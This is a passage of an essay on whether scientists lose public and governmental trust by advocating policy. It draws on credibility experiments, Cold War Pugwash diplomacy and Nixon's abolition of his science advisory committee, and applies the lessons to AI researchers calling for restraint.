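In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults the biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given about climate change. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. In stronger versions he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without naming a policy, called for limits on emissions from coal power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

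Only the demand about nuclear power hurt the scientist's credibility, and only slightly, according to *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* (Eos, 2016). Readers' opinion of scientists in general barely changed. Kotcher's team suspected that people were reacting more to nuclear power itself than to a scientist making demands. In *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* (The Conversation), a member of the team adds that readers rated every version as more scientific than political, so the experiment can't show how they would react to party politics.

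The team recruited 1,235 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, which works out at about 200 for each version. Groups of that size would reveal a big loss of credibility but would often miss one smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average.)

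Most of the same researchers used Wilson again in 2015, in a larger experiment with 2,453 Americans. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), he wrote in USA Today about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some readers saw only his account of the danger. Others also saw him ask for a law to warn the public, for example with restaurant signs linking hand washing and flu. A third group saw him ask for a law to impose a remedy, which for flu was a compulsory yearly shot for every American. The table shows how much higher or lower each of these two groups rated his credibility, on an eight-point scale, than readers who saw only the danger.

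| Topic | He asked for a law to warn people | He asked for a law to impose a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (may be chance) | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (may be chance) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (may be chance) | +0.17 (may be chance) |

Three of the eight demands made Wilson more credible, and one, for compulsory flu shots, made him less credible by about 0.27 standard deviations. Controversy alone doesn't explain the loss, because readers found the tougher climate law almost as controversial (3.51 out of five, against 3.64 for flu shots), and asking for it didn't reduce his credibility. Perhaps people mind more when a law affects their own bodies.

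Beall and colleagues found that readers' beliefs about Wilson's motives explained part of the effect, especially whether he seemed to want to serve the public or persuade it. Real climate scientists can't assume the public will see their motives favorably. In a 2016 Pew survey cited in *There is not one public* (2026), only 23% of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate research findings most of the time.

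In a recent Dutch experiment, readers found a scientist slightly more credible when he advocated action. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he kept to the facts. In the other he wrote, "So my message to everyone is: get rid of those garden tiles!" and mentioned that he had removed his own. The advocate's credibility rating was higher by at most 0.2 points out of seven, and his readers felt no more inclined to change their gardens. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so the result may not apply to more contentious subjects. The advocate also wrote in a more personal style, which may explain some of the difference.

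### Trusted, but less neutral

All three teams measured credibility with the same nine questions. Readers rated how expert, intelligent, competent, honest, trustworthy, sincere and sensitive the scientist was, and how much he cared and worried about society. The last three questions measure goodwill, which a scientist can easily show by campaigning, and none measures impartiality. In the Dutch experiment, the advocate gained most on sensitivity, but more of his readers thought they were mostly getting the author's opinion.

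An advocate could therefore seem both kinder and less neutral, and end up with the same score. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) found something similar when they surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*. According to van Sebille and colleagues, respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who advocated was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest.

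That exchange is acceptable for a campaigner but worse for a panel whose report two rival governments are supposed to share, because much of the panel's value lies in being seen as neutral. According to *Advocacy*, Post and Bienzeisler concluded in 2024 that climate scientists may gain trust by presenting policies as options instead of imperatives. That favours Pielke's honest broker, although a small gain in public trust may not matter much to a scientist who thinks one of the options would be a disaster.

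Declaring one's values, which some philosophers recommend to panels, may also reduce trust. *Values in environmental research* describes two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values tended to seem less credible. The result depended on whether readers shared the values, whether the scientist's conclusions ran against those values, and whether the scientist was assessing the research or recommending a policy. A panel that published its ratio of missed harms to false alarms might therefore lose some readers' trust.

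### Endorsing a candidate

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 US presidential election. Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), and told half of them about the endorsement while the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang also offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had not. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* slightly more after reading about the endorsement, and neither group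 changed its views of the candidates. The survey took place about nine months after the election, when opinions may have been harder to shift than during the campaign.

Surprise made the loss worse. It was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. Beall and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where people who expected climate scientists to inform them trusted a persuasive message less, while people who expected persuasion trusted it more. If this holds for AI, an assessor who demands a law after promising only to report the evidence risks losing more trust than a declared campaigner who demands the same law. That risk may apply to the UN Panel's members when they write that legal incentives "are needed".

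The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists, by 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased, a fraction of what *Nature* lost. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data with other methods. They confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists in general.

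Newer data strengthen the case that when a journal endorses a candidate, the loss of trust extends beyond that journal. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 people, using real endorsements from 2020 and 2024. Some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. Those who saw the excerpts trusted science as a whole less and doubted its impartiality more. Moderates lost trust as well as conservatives, while liberals hardly reacted.

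In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* (2026), Pielke defends the right of individual scientists to speak politically, and says he does it all the time. He thinks a journal or national academy has much more to lose by siding with part of the public, because it claims to serve everyone. The distinction is sensible, but these experiments don't test it directly. Wilson was one man asking for a policy, while *Nature* was an institution backing a candidate, so either difference could explain why *Nature* fared worse.

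### Marches and posts

Much of what scientists do in public falls between asking for a policy and endorsing a party. In April 2017, scientists and their supporters held March for Science rallies across the United States. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed Americans three days before the rallies and two days after. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, but attitudes to scientific research itself hardly changed. Other news that week may have contributed, though this is less likely because the surveys were only five days apart.

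The organisers called the march political but not partisan. Pielke doesn't believe them and considers the march stealth partisan advocacy at best. He cites a survey of 110 scientists who took part, in which about 72% were Democrats and one was a Republican. Conservatives could see that the marchers leaned Democratic, whatever the organisers intended.

Research on social media posts has found similar results. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) looked at almost 98,000 American academics on Twitter and found that 44% had taken a political position on at least one of five issues, including abortion, immigration and climate action, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans made-up academic profiles with posts based on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. On average, people found strongly Republican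 scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. For moderately Republican and moderately Democratic scientists, the drops were 9% and 7%.

The averages combine the views of Democrats and Republicans. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican-leaning ones less, while Republicans generally preferred scientists who leaned moderately Republican. Neutral scientists were the most trusted overall because neither group strongly objected to them. This result gives some support to neutral assessment when readers are divided, as the readers of an international report on AI are.

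However, staying neutral only partly protects trust. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that Republicans trusted an economist less when he shared research whose message they disliked, and less still if he also signalled that he was on the left. Kotcher's team similarly found that conservatives gave Wilson lower ratings even when he demanded nothing. A scientist with unwelcome findings may keep a little more trust by not adding a demand, but can't avoid displeasing people with the findings themselves.

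### Averages and opponents

*Nature*'s loss looks far bigger than Wilson's partly because Zhang reported the reactions of Biden and Trump supporters separately. The analysis covered 2,349 Biden supporters and 1,536 Trump supporters. If we average their reactions, *Nature*'s rating for being well informed fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, almost exactly what Wilson lost by demanding compulsory flu shots. The match is a coincidence, since the two experiments used different questions. But anyone who saw only the average would think the endorsement was a modest mistake, and would miss that trust fell sharply among Trump supporters and rose slightly among Biden supporters.

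Wilson's results in the table are averages across all readers, so his climate demand may also have pleased some and annoyed others. The evidence on this is mixed. In the Dutch experiment, people who worried little about climate change found the advocate less credible than the neutral author, and those who worried a lot found him more credible, although the difference was small. But conservatives in Kotcher's study seem to have disliked Wilson about equally whether he advocated or not.

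When a scientist wants to influence rival states, the least friendly audience often matters more than the average one, because an AI treaty needs the agreement of the government that likes it least. Nationality might affect trust there as party does in these experiments, with Chinese readers discounting an American campaigner and American readers discounting a Chinese one. This is a guess, since Zhang compared Americans only with other Americans.

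### What people want and what scientists fear

Most people say in surveys that they want scientists to get involved. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports a much larger survey, of 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in society and policymaking.

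These answers give campaigners less support than they appear to. Respondents may have taken engaging in policymaking to mean something like writing a chapter of the Safety Report, rather than marching for a ban on superintelligence. People who welcome advocacy in principle probably also picture a scientist who agrees with them. The Americans who disliked Wilson's demand for compulsory flu shots might well have told a pollster that scientists should speak up. The 68-country survey also cautions that distrust among even a small minority may affect whether policymakers use scientific evidence.

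Many scientists expect a worse reception than the public gives them. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists how much political posts would reduce a scientist's credibility, and they overestimated the loss. The scientists thought it more acceptable to express opinions within one's own field than outside it. Boykoff and Oonk (2018) surveyed American climate researchers and found broad support for advocating evidence-based climate science, but disagreement about advocating particular policies.

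Part of the explanation is that scientists also fear losing their colleagues' trust. This fear came up repeatedly in the interviews reported in *Advocacy*, held in 2018 with 27 climate scientists in the United States and 20 in Britain. One scientist said a senior researcher had publicly accused him and his friends, without naming them, of seeking fame. Younger scientists often wanted to advocate more but planned to wait until they had established their reputations. Some had tried speaking as private citizens, but audiences still saw them as experts. Even staying silent had led people to accuse one scientist of siding with the opposition.

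Surveys of the public don't measure whether advocacy hurts a scientist's standing with colleagues. A young researcher needs a job and the support of referees more than she needs public approval, and Rowland lost years of seminar invitations because he campaigned against CFCs. Public tolerance for advocacy may therefore do little to change who advocates, which would leave most of the campaigning to people with secure posts and famous names.

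### From one post to a campaign

The experimenters mostly showed people a single message and questioned them minutes later. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, an account of the *Nature* study for other researchers, Zhang says it is hard to know whether the effects lasted. A real campaigner speaks for years, and an experiment with one Facebook post can't show whether each new statement would reduce trust a little more or the public would get used to the campaigning and stop caring.

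These experiments also left out replies from opponents. Wilson's readers never saw an industry advertisement calling him a fraud or a politician asking who paid him. They saw only his post, not the interview it promoted. Opponents have less reason to attack a scientist who asks for nothing, so their replies may make campaigning damage trust more in real life than in a survey. Kotcher's team also made Wilson an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist. They suspected that a woman or a non-white scientist would have had less freedom to advocate. They didn't test rallies or civil disobedience, which annoy people in ways that a post doesn't.

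All of these people were members of the public, apart from the scientists and 135 journalists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed. Like the public, the journalists punished scientists from the other side. They were much harder on Republican scientists than on Democratic ones, probably because many of the journalists were liberals. Ministers and diplomats have their own experts and interests, and they may remember for years who embarrassed them, so evidence about their trust has to come from history.

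### AI scientists

Americans already view AI scientists more negatively overall than climate scientists or scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) report this in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used a national panel of US adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents judged whether each group was credible and prudent, overcame bias, corrected its errors and benefited people like them. AI scientists were rated lower mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

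That complaint could help or hurt a researcher who calls for restraint. She might seem more prudent than her colleagues because she shares the public's worry, but she might also remind people that scientists like her built the systems she now wants to restrict. In a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Walter suggested that the unease showed a need for open and continuing assessment of how well AI regulation by companies or governments was working. Scientists doing that work would be acting as assessors rather than campaigners, though campaigners would welcome the results.

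One advantage for AI scientists is that Americans' views of them depend less on politics than their views of climate scientists do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and also found that AI was not a polarised issue. But Democrats and Republicans in that survey differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, which may limit the advantage AI scientists have when they speak out.

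The climate and flu experiments offer some hints about how people would judge a researcher who calls for a pause. A registry of AI incidents resembles the hand-washing signs, since it would inform people and restrict almost nobody. A pause or a ban on superintelligence would impose something on people, as the flu shots did, and how much trust the researcher lost would probably depend on how the audience felt about the measure. Anyone who already fears AI might think better of her for it, while someone who hopes AI will cure a parent's illness might not.

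Her position would become harder if one American party supported the pause and the other opposed it. Half the country could then hear the demand she had made for years as an endorsement of that party. Campaigners can lower that risk by recruiting from both sides, as the organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration did.

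## Pugwash: what Cold War scientist diplomacy cost and gained

During the Cold War, American, Soviet and British officials wrote many memos and letters about scientists who tried to influence them. Many of these concern the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which since 1957 have brought scientists from rival states together for private talks, at first mostly about nuclear weapons. These documents are better evidence of how governments treat scientists they suspect of taking sides than any survey is.

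### From a manifesto to a private meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the press in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nine other prominent scientists also signed. It warned that nuclear weapons threatened "the continued existence of mankind", urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two of the signatories held office in the communist-dominated World Peace Council, but none was Soviet. Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who sent a friendly but cautious reply with the approval of the Communist Party's leaders. Skobel'tsyn asked to meet and edit the text first, but Russell published it without him.

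Two years later Skobel'tsyn did come to a meeting. Cyrus Eaton, a rich American industrialist, paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to gather in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of studies based on archives in several countries, describes how the organisers turned that gathering into an institution. A committee of five, including Russell and Skobel'tsyn, decided whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", in the words of Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who ran the organisation from 1959 to 1973. They read each other's papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days, on the understanding that nobody would reveal who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and organised picnics and concerts where people could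 talk without an agenda.

Rotblat managed much of what outsiders learned about Pugwash. Its July 1964 newsletter lists him as editor, and he also published conference proceedings and was for decades the organisation's main historian. The official accounts could understate conflict. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the public statement said that discussions had "proceeded in a cordial and constructive atmosphere". The Soviet delegates told their superiors that they had quarrelled with the Americans from the beginning, and named the biochemist Paul Doty as a repeated source of conflict. The historian Fabian Lüscher, who studied the delegation's reports, points out that its members needed to show the party how staunchly they had defended its line. They may have exaggerated the quarrels as much as the public statement played them down.

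The manifesto had made demands of governments, but the organisers presented the meetings as neutral ground, and they never fully chose between advocacy and neutrality. In 1958 they issued the Vienna Declaration, a statement on the need to end war and the arms race, and had it read to an audience of 10,000. Yet they were wary of the word "peace" because in the West it sounded like Soviet propaganda.

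They also kept their distance from supporters who were too outspoken. Eaton praised the Soviet Union in public and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. By then, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the committee had stopped asking him to fund its conferences and was refusing even his secretarial help. Russell, who had launched the manifesto that led to the conferences, took up civil disobedience the same year and later staged a mock trial of President Lyndon Johnson over the Vietnam War. He had become a liability to the conferences. In 1967 an American participant worried that the publicity would make it harder to get letters of recommendation from senators.

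### Who the Soviet scientists spoke for

Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist who led the early Soviet delegations, had been a deputy minister and was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One of his three companions at the first conference, in Nova Scotia, was officially a translator but was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegation received twelve pages of instructions, including points for its opening statement. At the third, Topchiev read out a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took this as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. Topchiev reported home that his delegation had persuaded them that the telegram instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government.

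That was self-serving, but he had a point. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is still the main study of the Soviet side, described a "paradox of state strength". Scientists in a centralised dictatorship could hardly criticise their government but could reach the people who ran it, while Western scientists could speak freely but often lacked access to anyone important.

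Lüscher's documents show how Leo Szilard's ideas reached the Soviet leadership. At the 1958 conference in Canada, the Hungarian-American physicist suggested unofficial disarmament talks between ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. By June, Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme had put the idea to Khrushchev, and the party leadership had approved it. The talks began in Moscow in December 1960. But when Szilard sent a paper in 1959 defending the balance of terror, Topchiev passed it to the party's Central Committee with a sharply worded summary and advised against printing it in the Soviet press.

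An American at Pugwash therefore couldn't tell whether a Soviet colleague believed what he was saying. But the American could still learn what the Soviet government might accept, and be fairly confident that his answer would reach it. For arms control, that was often more useful than a sincere private opinion. However, this only worked if the other government wanted to listen. China's government stopped sending scientists after 1960 and didn't resume until 1985, and it could also withdraw them from today's AI dialogues.

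### The price in Washington and London

In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the Pugwash conferences. FAS reprinted its fifteen conclusions, some of which the Soviet archives have since confirmed. The staff wrote that the Soviet Academy, which was under party discipline, chose the Soviet delegates, and that these delegates had far more political and diplomatic experience than the Americans, who attended merely as individuals. The rule that participants attend as individuals was meant to show Pugwash's neutrality, but the Senate staff thought it left the two sides unevenly matched.

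Other conclusions went well beyond the evidence. The staff claimed that the meetings tended to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression, and that the Americans generally didn't understand how international communism worked. They also complained of secrecy, since Khrushchev had received the full proceedings while the American public had not. Meeting in private helped participants speak frankly, but it also gave outsiders a reason to distrust them.

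The historian Paul Rubinson finds that the report had no immediate effect on the American group, several of whose members had good access to the Kennedy administration. But its charges persisted. During the 1963 hearings on the test ban treaty, conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to the American engineer Jerome Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 and had been planning new nuclear tests all along. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, although the scientists Wiesner met may not have known that it would. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's staff returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

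Suspicion also cost money. The American group had given up Eaton's cheques, and when it approached about thirty foundations in 1963, at least fifteen gave nothing. It had hoped for a yearly budget of $50,000 and usually managed on about half. In 1967, after newspapers revealed that the CIA had secretly funded many academic and cultural organisations, the group's leaders had to reassure each other that none of the money had reached them. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for historians of international security.

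British officials shared the American suspicions but also saw an opportunity. Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, the Foreign Office asked Washington who the American delegates would be and whether it planned to plant official views there. Rubinson infers that both governments hoped to turn Pugwash into a mouthpiece for the West. By then, people close to the British government, such as its scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, were attending the conferences. In 1965 the Foreign Office learned that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants beforehand but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting". Western delegates had far more freedom than Soviet ones, but their governments also tried to use them.

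Officials in Washington most resented the public statements. After the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, the organisers announced that a working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador for Soviet affairs, replied that the statement served Soviet propaganda and made him doubt "the usefulness of the entire exercise". The physicist Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, went to the next conference believing that Washington was treating it as a test. He later admitted that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, but Thompson still complained about that conference's statements.

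### How good is the evidence of success?

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) says Pugwash is widely credited with laying the foundations for five arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". The prize shows that the Nobel committee valued those efforts highly, but it is weak evidence that they caused the 1963 treaty.

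There is a reasonable case that Pugwash influenced the test ban. Nine of its first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of a ban, and the hardest technical problem was detecting violations. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviet government thought the inspectors would spy. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. That December, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept a few of these stations on Soviet soil.

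But the two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It didn't ban underground tests, which the scientists' best-known technical proposal had addressed.

Wiesner gives the strongest evidence for a less direct kind of influence. After the Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban, and he then became Kennedy's science adviser. In a 1987 letter he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". This is first-hand testimony, but he gave it more than twenty years later and had always believed in the meetings. The test ban may also have owed something to the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and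 to the American editor Norman Cousins, who was carrying messages between them.

The argument about missile defence took longer. At the Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued for limiting defences because a country that builds them may prompt its rival to build more missiles. Many Soviet officials found it strange that anyone should object to defence, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defence in 1967. In 1972 his government signed a treaty that restricted it. The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig, who studied the treaty's background, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". They may well have helped Soviet officials understand the argument. By 1972, however, the United States was building its own missile defence, which gave Moscow a simpler reason to want limits.

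Historians disagree about how much Pugwash mattered. Kraft and Sachse want to move away from a "preoccupation with influence narrowly defined". They treat Pugwash as interesting in itself, as a place where scientists entered diplomacy, and suggest that its long survival is a sign of its usefulness. Evangelista, in a commentary in their book, complains that many chapters are "curiously devoid" of discussion of Pugwash's actual impact on war and peace. His complaint seems fair, since an organisation can last for decades because its participants enjoy it, whether or not it has much impact.

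Scholars also disagree about what Moscow wanted. Doubravka Olšáková, working from Czech archives, argues that the Soviet leadership preferred to promote its peace proposals through Pugwash. Evangelista found that in the early years the Soviet Foreign Ministry much preferred openly pro-communist organisations, until Khrushchev, whom Szilard had won over, overruled it. If Evangelista is right, scientists changed Khrushchev's mind, at least about the value of talking to them.

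Historians may never settle these arguments from the archives, because the leaders of Pugwash preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone, and their committee's minutes are usually cursory. This protected confidences but left unrecorded much of the evidence that would show whether the private discussions changed anything.

### What opened the doors

Two American members of Pugwash tried to interest the Eisenhower administration in it, with very different results. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, returned from the 1958 conference and immediately told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger American security. In March 1960 the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, a Pugwash founder, visited the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and gave him what Kistiakowsky called "a hard sell of the Pugwash conferences".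 Kistiakowsky told him he was not at all sure of their value.

Wiesner and Rabinowitch had taken part in the same private meetings and heard much the same proposals, but only Wiesner already had a position close to the president. Topchiev's standing in Moscow helped him in the same way. Personal ties to government therefore explain access better than silence or technical ideas do, although two men are a small sample and Wiesner may also have been more persuasive.

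Ties to government weaken when people leave office. In September 1964, after Wiesner had left his post as science adviser, he and Doty cabled the White House to ask for a presidential greeting to the Karlovy Vary conference, like those Kennedy had sent to earlier conferences. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused, saying Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. Some years later, American science advisers lost their White House office.

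Public silence did more to keep Western governments' goodwill than to win it. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned Feld in 1965 not to dismiss the State Department's complaints, because Pugwash was most useful as an informal sounding board for ideas that were not yet official policy. Officials can't test such an idea at a meeting whose participants may publicly denounce them the next day. Moscow, by contrast, liked publicity, and within a month of the first conference the Central Committee had ordered a press campaign about it. Complete public silence would have pleased Washington but removed one of the Soviet leadership's reasons for sending anyone.

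Technical proposals gave governments something to agree on once they wanted an agreement. Khrushchev became interested in the black-box seismographs soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but they could not have made him want a treaty.

### Pauling's petition

The American chemist Linus Pauling campaigned in public. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests "now". He had collected the signatures of 9,235 scientists, including 37 Nobel laureates, without the help of any organisation. In June 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee ordered him to disclose who had helped him gather them. He refused, and risked prosecution for contempt. Magazines called him a communist sympathiser, and he spent years suing them for libel, with mixed success.

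About 41% of the signatures came from socialist countries, and these are weak evidence of what the scientists thought. In August 1957 the Soviet Communist Party had ordered the collection of 198 scientists' signatures for a statement supporting its own test ban proposal, and the names appeared. Two years earlier, Skobel'tsyn had declined to sign a manifesto that the party hadn't edited. Signatures from a dictatorship mostly show that its government doesn't object to the demand. That is useful to know if the demand is for a treaty, but a diplomat could learn it by asking the government.

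Pauling also attended four Pugwash conferences between 1958 and 1962. He sued his critics, which made him a poor fit for organisers who avoided controversy, and they found him troublesome. He later claimed, without evidence, that they had taken $100,000 from the CIA.

His petition did not make him a presidential adviser like Wiesner, but it added to public alarm about radioactive fallout. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* credits the "Ban the Bomb" marches with "a major impetus" towards the 1963 treaty, and says that Western scientists had little political power compared with such mass movements. The terms of the treaty fit that view fairly well. Governments banned the tests that scattered fallout over people's homes and went on testing underground, where the public noticed much less. They also had a technical reason, since each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere without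 sending inspectors to the other's territory. Still, the treaty removed most of what had frightened the campaigners, while seismic experts were still working on detecting underground tests decades later.

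## Three cases where advocacy was blamed for lost standing: US science advisers, nuclear winter and the IPCC

Jerome Wiesner could bring what he learned at Pugwash into the White House because he sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). President Eisenhower gave this group of mostly academic scientists direct access to him in 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. President Nixon abolished it in January 1973, after members and former members had publicly opposed his plans. The records of this case, of Carl Sagan's publicity for nuclear winter in 1983, and of the IPCC's troubles in 2009 and 2010 only partly support the lesson people have drawn from them, that advocacy damages scientists' standing.

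### Garwin's testimony

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the first test of a hydrogen bomb, served on PSAC under Kennedy and Johnson and again under Nixon. In 1969 Nixon asked for two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Garwin chaired one of them. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that his panel told Nixon to end the contracts and withdraw government support. The other review, by officials, was also very unfavourable. Nixon went ahead anyway and kept Garwin's report secret.

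Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970, after the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had mentioned the report in public. Garwin told them that one SST would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He also said that the aviation agency had issued a looser specification each time Boeing missed one. He then wrote to newspapers, went on television and visited the plane's supporters in Congress. That year the House approved funding for the plane by 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress ended the programme a few months later.

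Former advisers had already clashed with the White House over missile defence. In March 1969 Hans Bethe, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and others told a Senate subcommittee that attacking missiles could easily get through the planned system and that building it could start a new arms race. Nixon announced a modified version of the system the same month.

Garwin always said that he was speaking for himself. According to *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025), he compared himself to "a lawyer who has many clients", who may serve both Congress and the president if he doesn't use one client's information for the other. But a lawyer wouldn't normally act for both sides of a dispute, and by 1970 Congress and the White House were on opposite sides of this one. Defenders of confidential advice used the same comparison to argue that advisers should keep quiet. Primack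 and von Hippel rejected the comparison in *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974) because they thought a science adviser owed loyalty first to the nation as a whole.

### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In the autumn of 1972, PSAC's members learned of their dismissal at a meeting that was supposed to be about improving their relations with the president. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Guyford Stever, who was arriving late. Stever ran the National Science Foundation, which took over many of the White House science office's duties.

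In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) agrees that public opposition was an immediate reason for the abolition but thinks it simplistic to blame missile defence alone. Kennedy had enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, which took over the military questions on which the scientists had built their reputation. They were left with subjects such as car emissions, where analysis seldom gave a clear answer. Johnson then began to lose confidence in them. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, Wiesner recalls disagreements with Johnson that had nothing to do with Vietnam, over crewed space flight and an earlier SST plan. HuffPost's *When A President Banishes Science From The White House* also cites Nixon's dislike of academics. Between 1969 and 1974, research's share of non-defence discretionary spending fell from 21.2% to 14%.

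The timing also complicates the story. Garwin testified in 1970, yet the Nixon Library's *Conversation 048-001* lists him at a meeting with the president in February 1971, and he stayed on the committee until 1972. Nixon abolished the committee only after he had won re-election. His reorganisation plan also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had campaigned against the airliner he backed.

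The historian Sarah Bridger blames dissent most strongly, writing in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011) that Nixon dismantled the advisory system when a handful of advisers opposed him in public. Von Hippel, who knew Garwin well, is more careful. He writes in *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* (Peace Magazine, 2025) that the abolition was "probably in significant part" due to Garwin's going public. That seems about right, since a president who still found the committee useful might have put up with Garwin or simply dropped him.

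Nixon showed little sign of objecting to scientists' campaigning in itself. In December 1970 DuBridge's successor as science adviser, Edward David, issued a statement in favour of the SST with 34 prominent scientists and engineers. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, gave senators a list of scientists who supported missile defence. The White House objected to the side Garwin took. Some of Garwin's opponents did question the critics' honesty, and Senator Barry Goldwater accused scientists of lending their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities". But Garwin gained influence in Congress by testifying, partly because he had seen the programme from the inside.

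Congress had 60 days to react to Nixon's plan, and Stever was close to shock at how little anyone said. In July 1973 Nixon made Stever, who still headed the foundation, his science adviser as well, with no committee to support him. President Ford later restored a science office in the White House, though von Hippel thinks no later committee has matched PSAC's early influence.

### What happened to the quiet advisers

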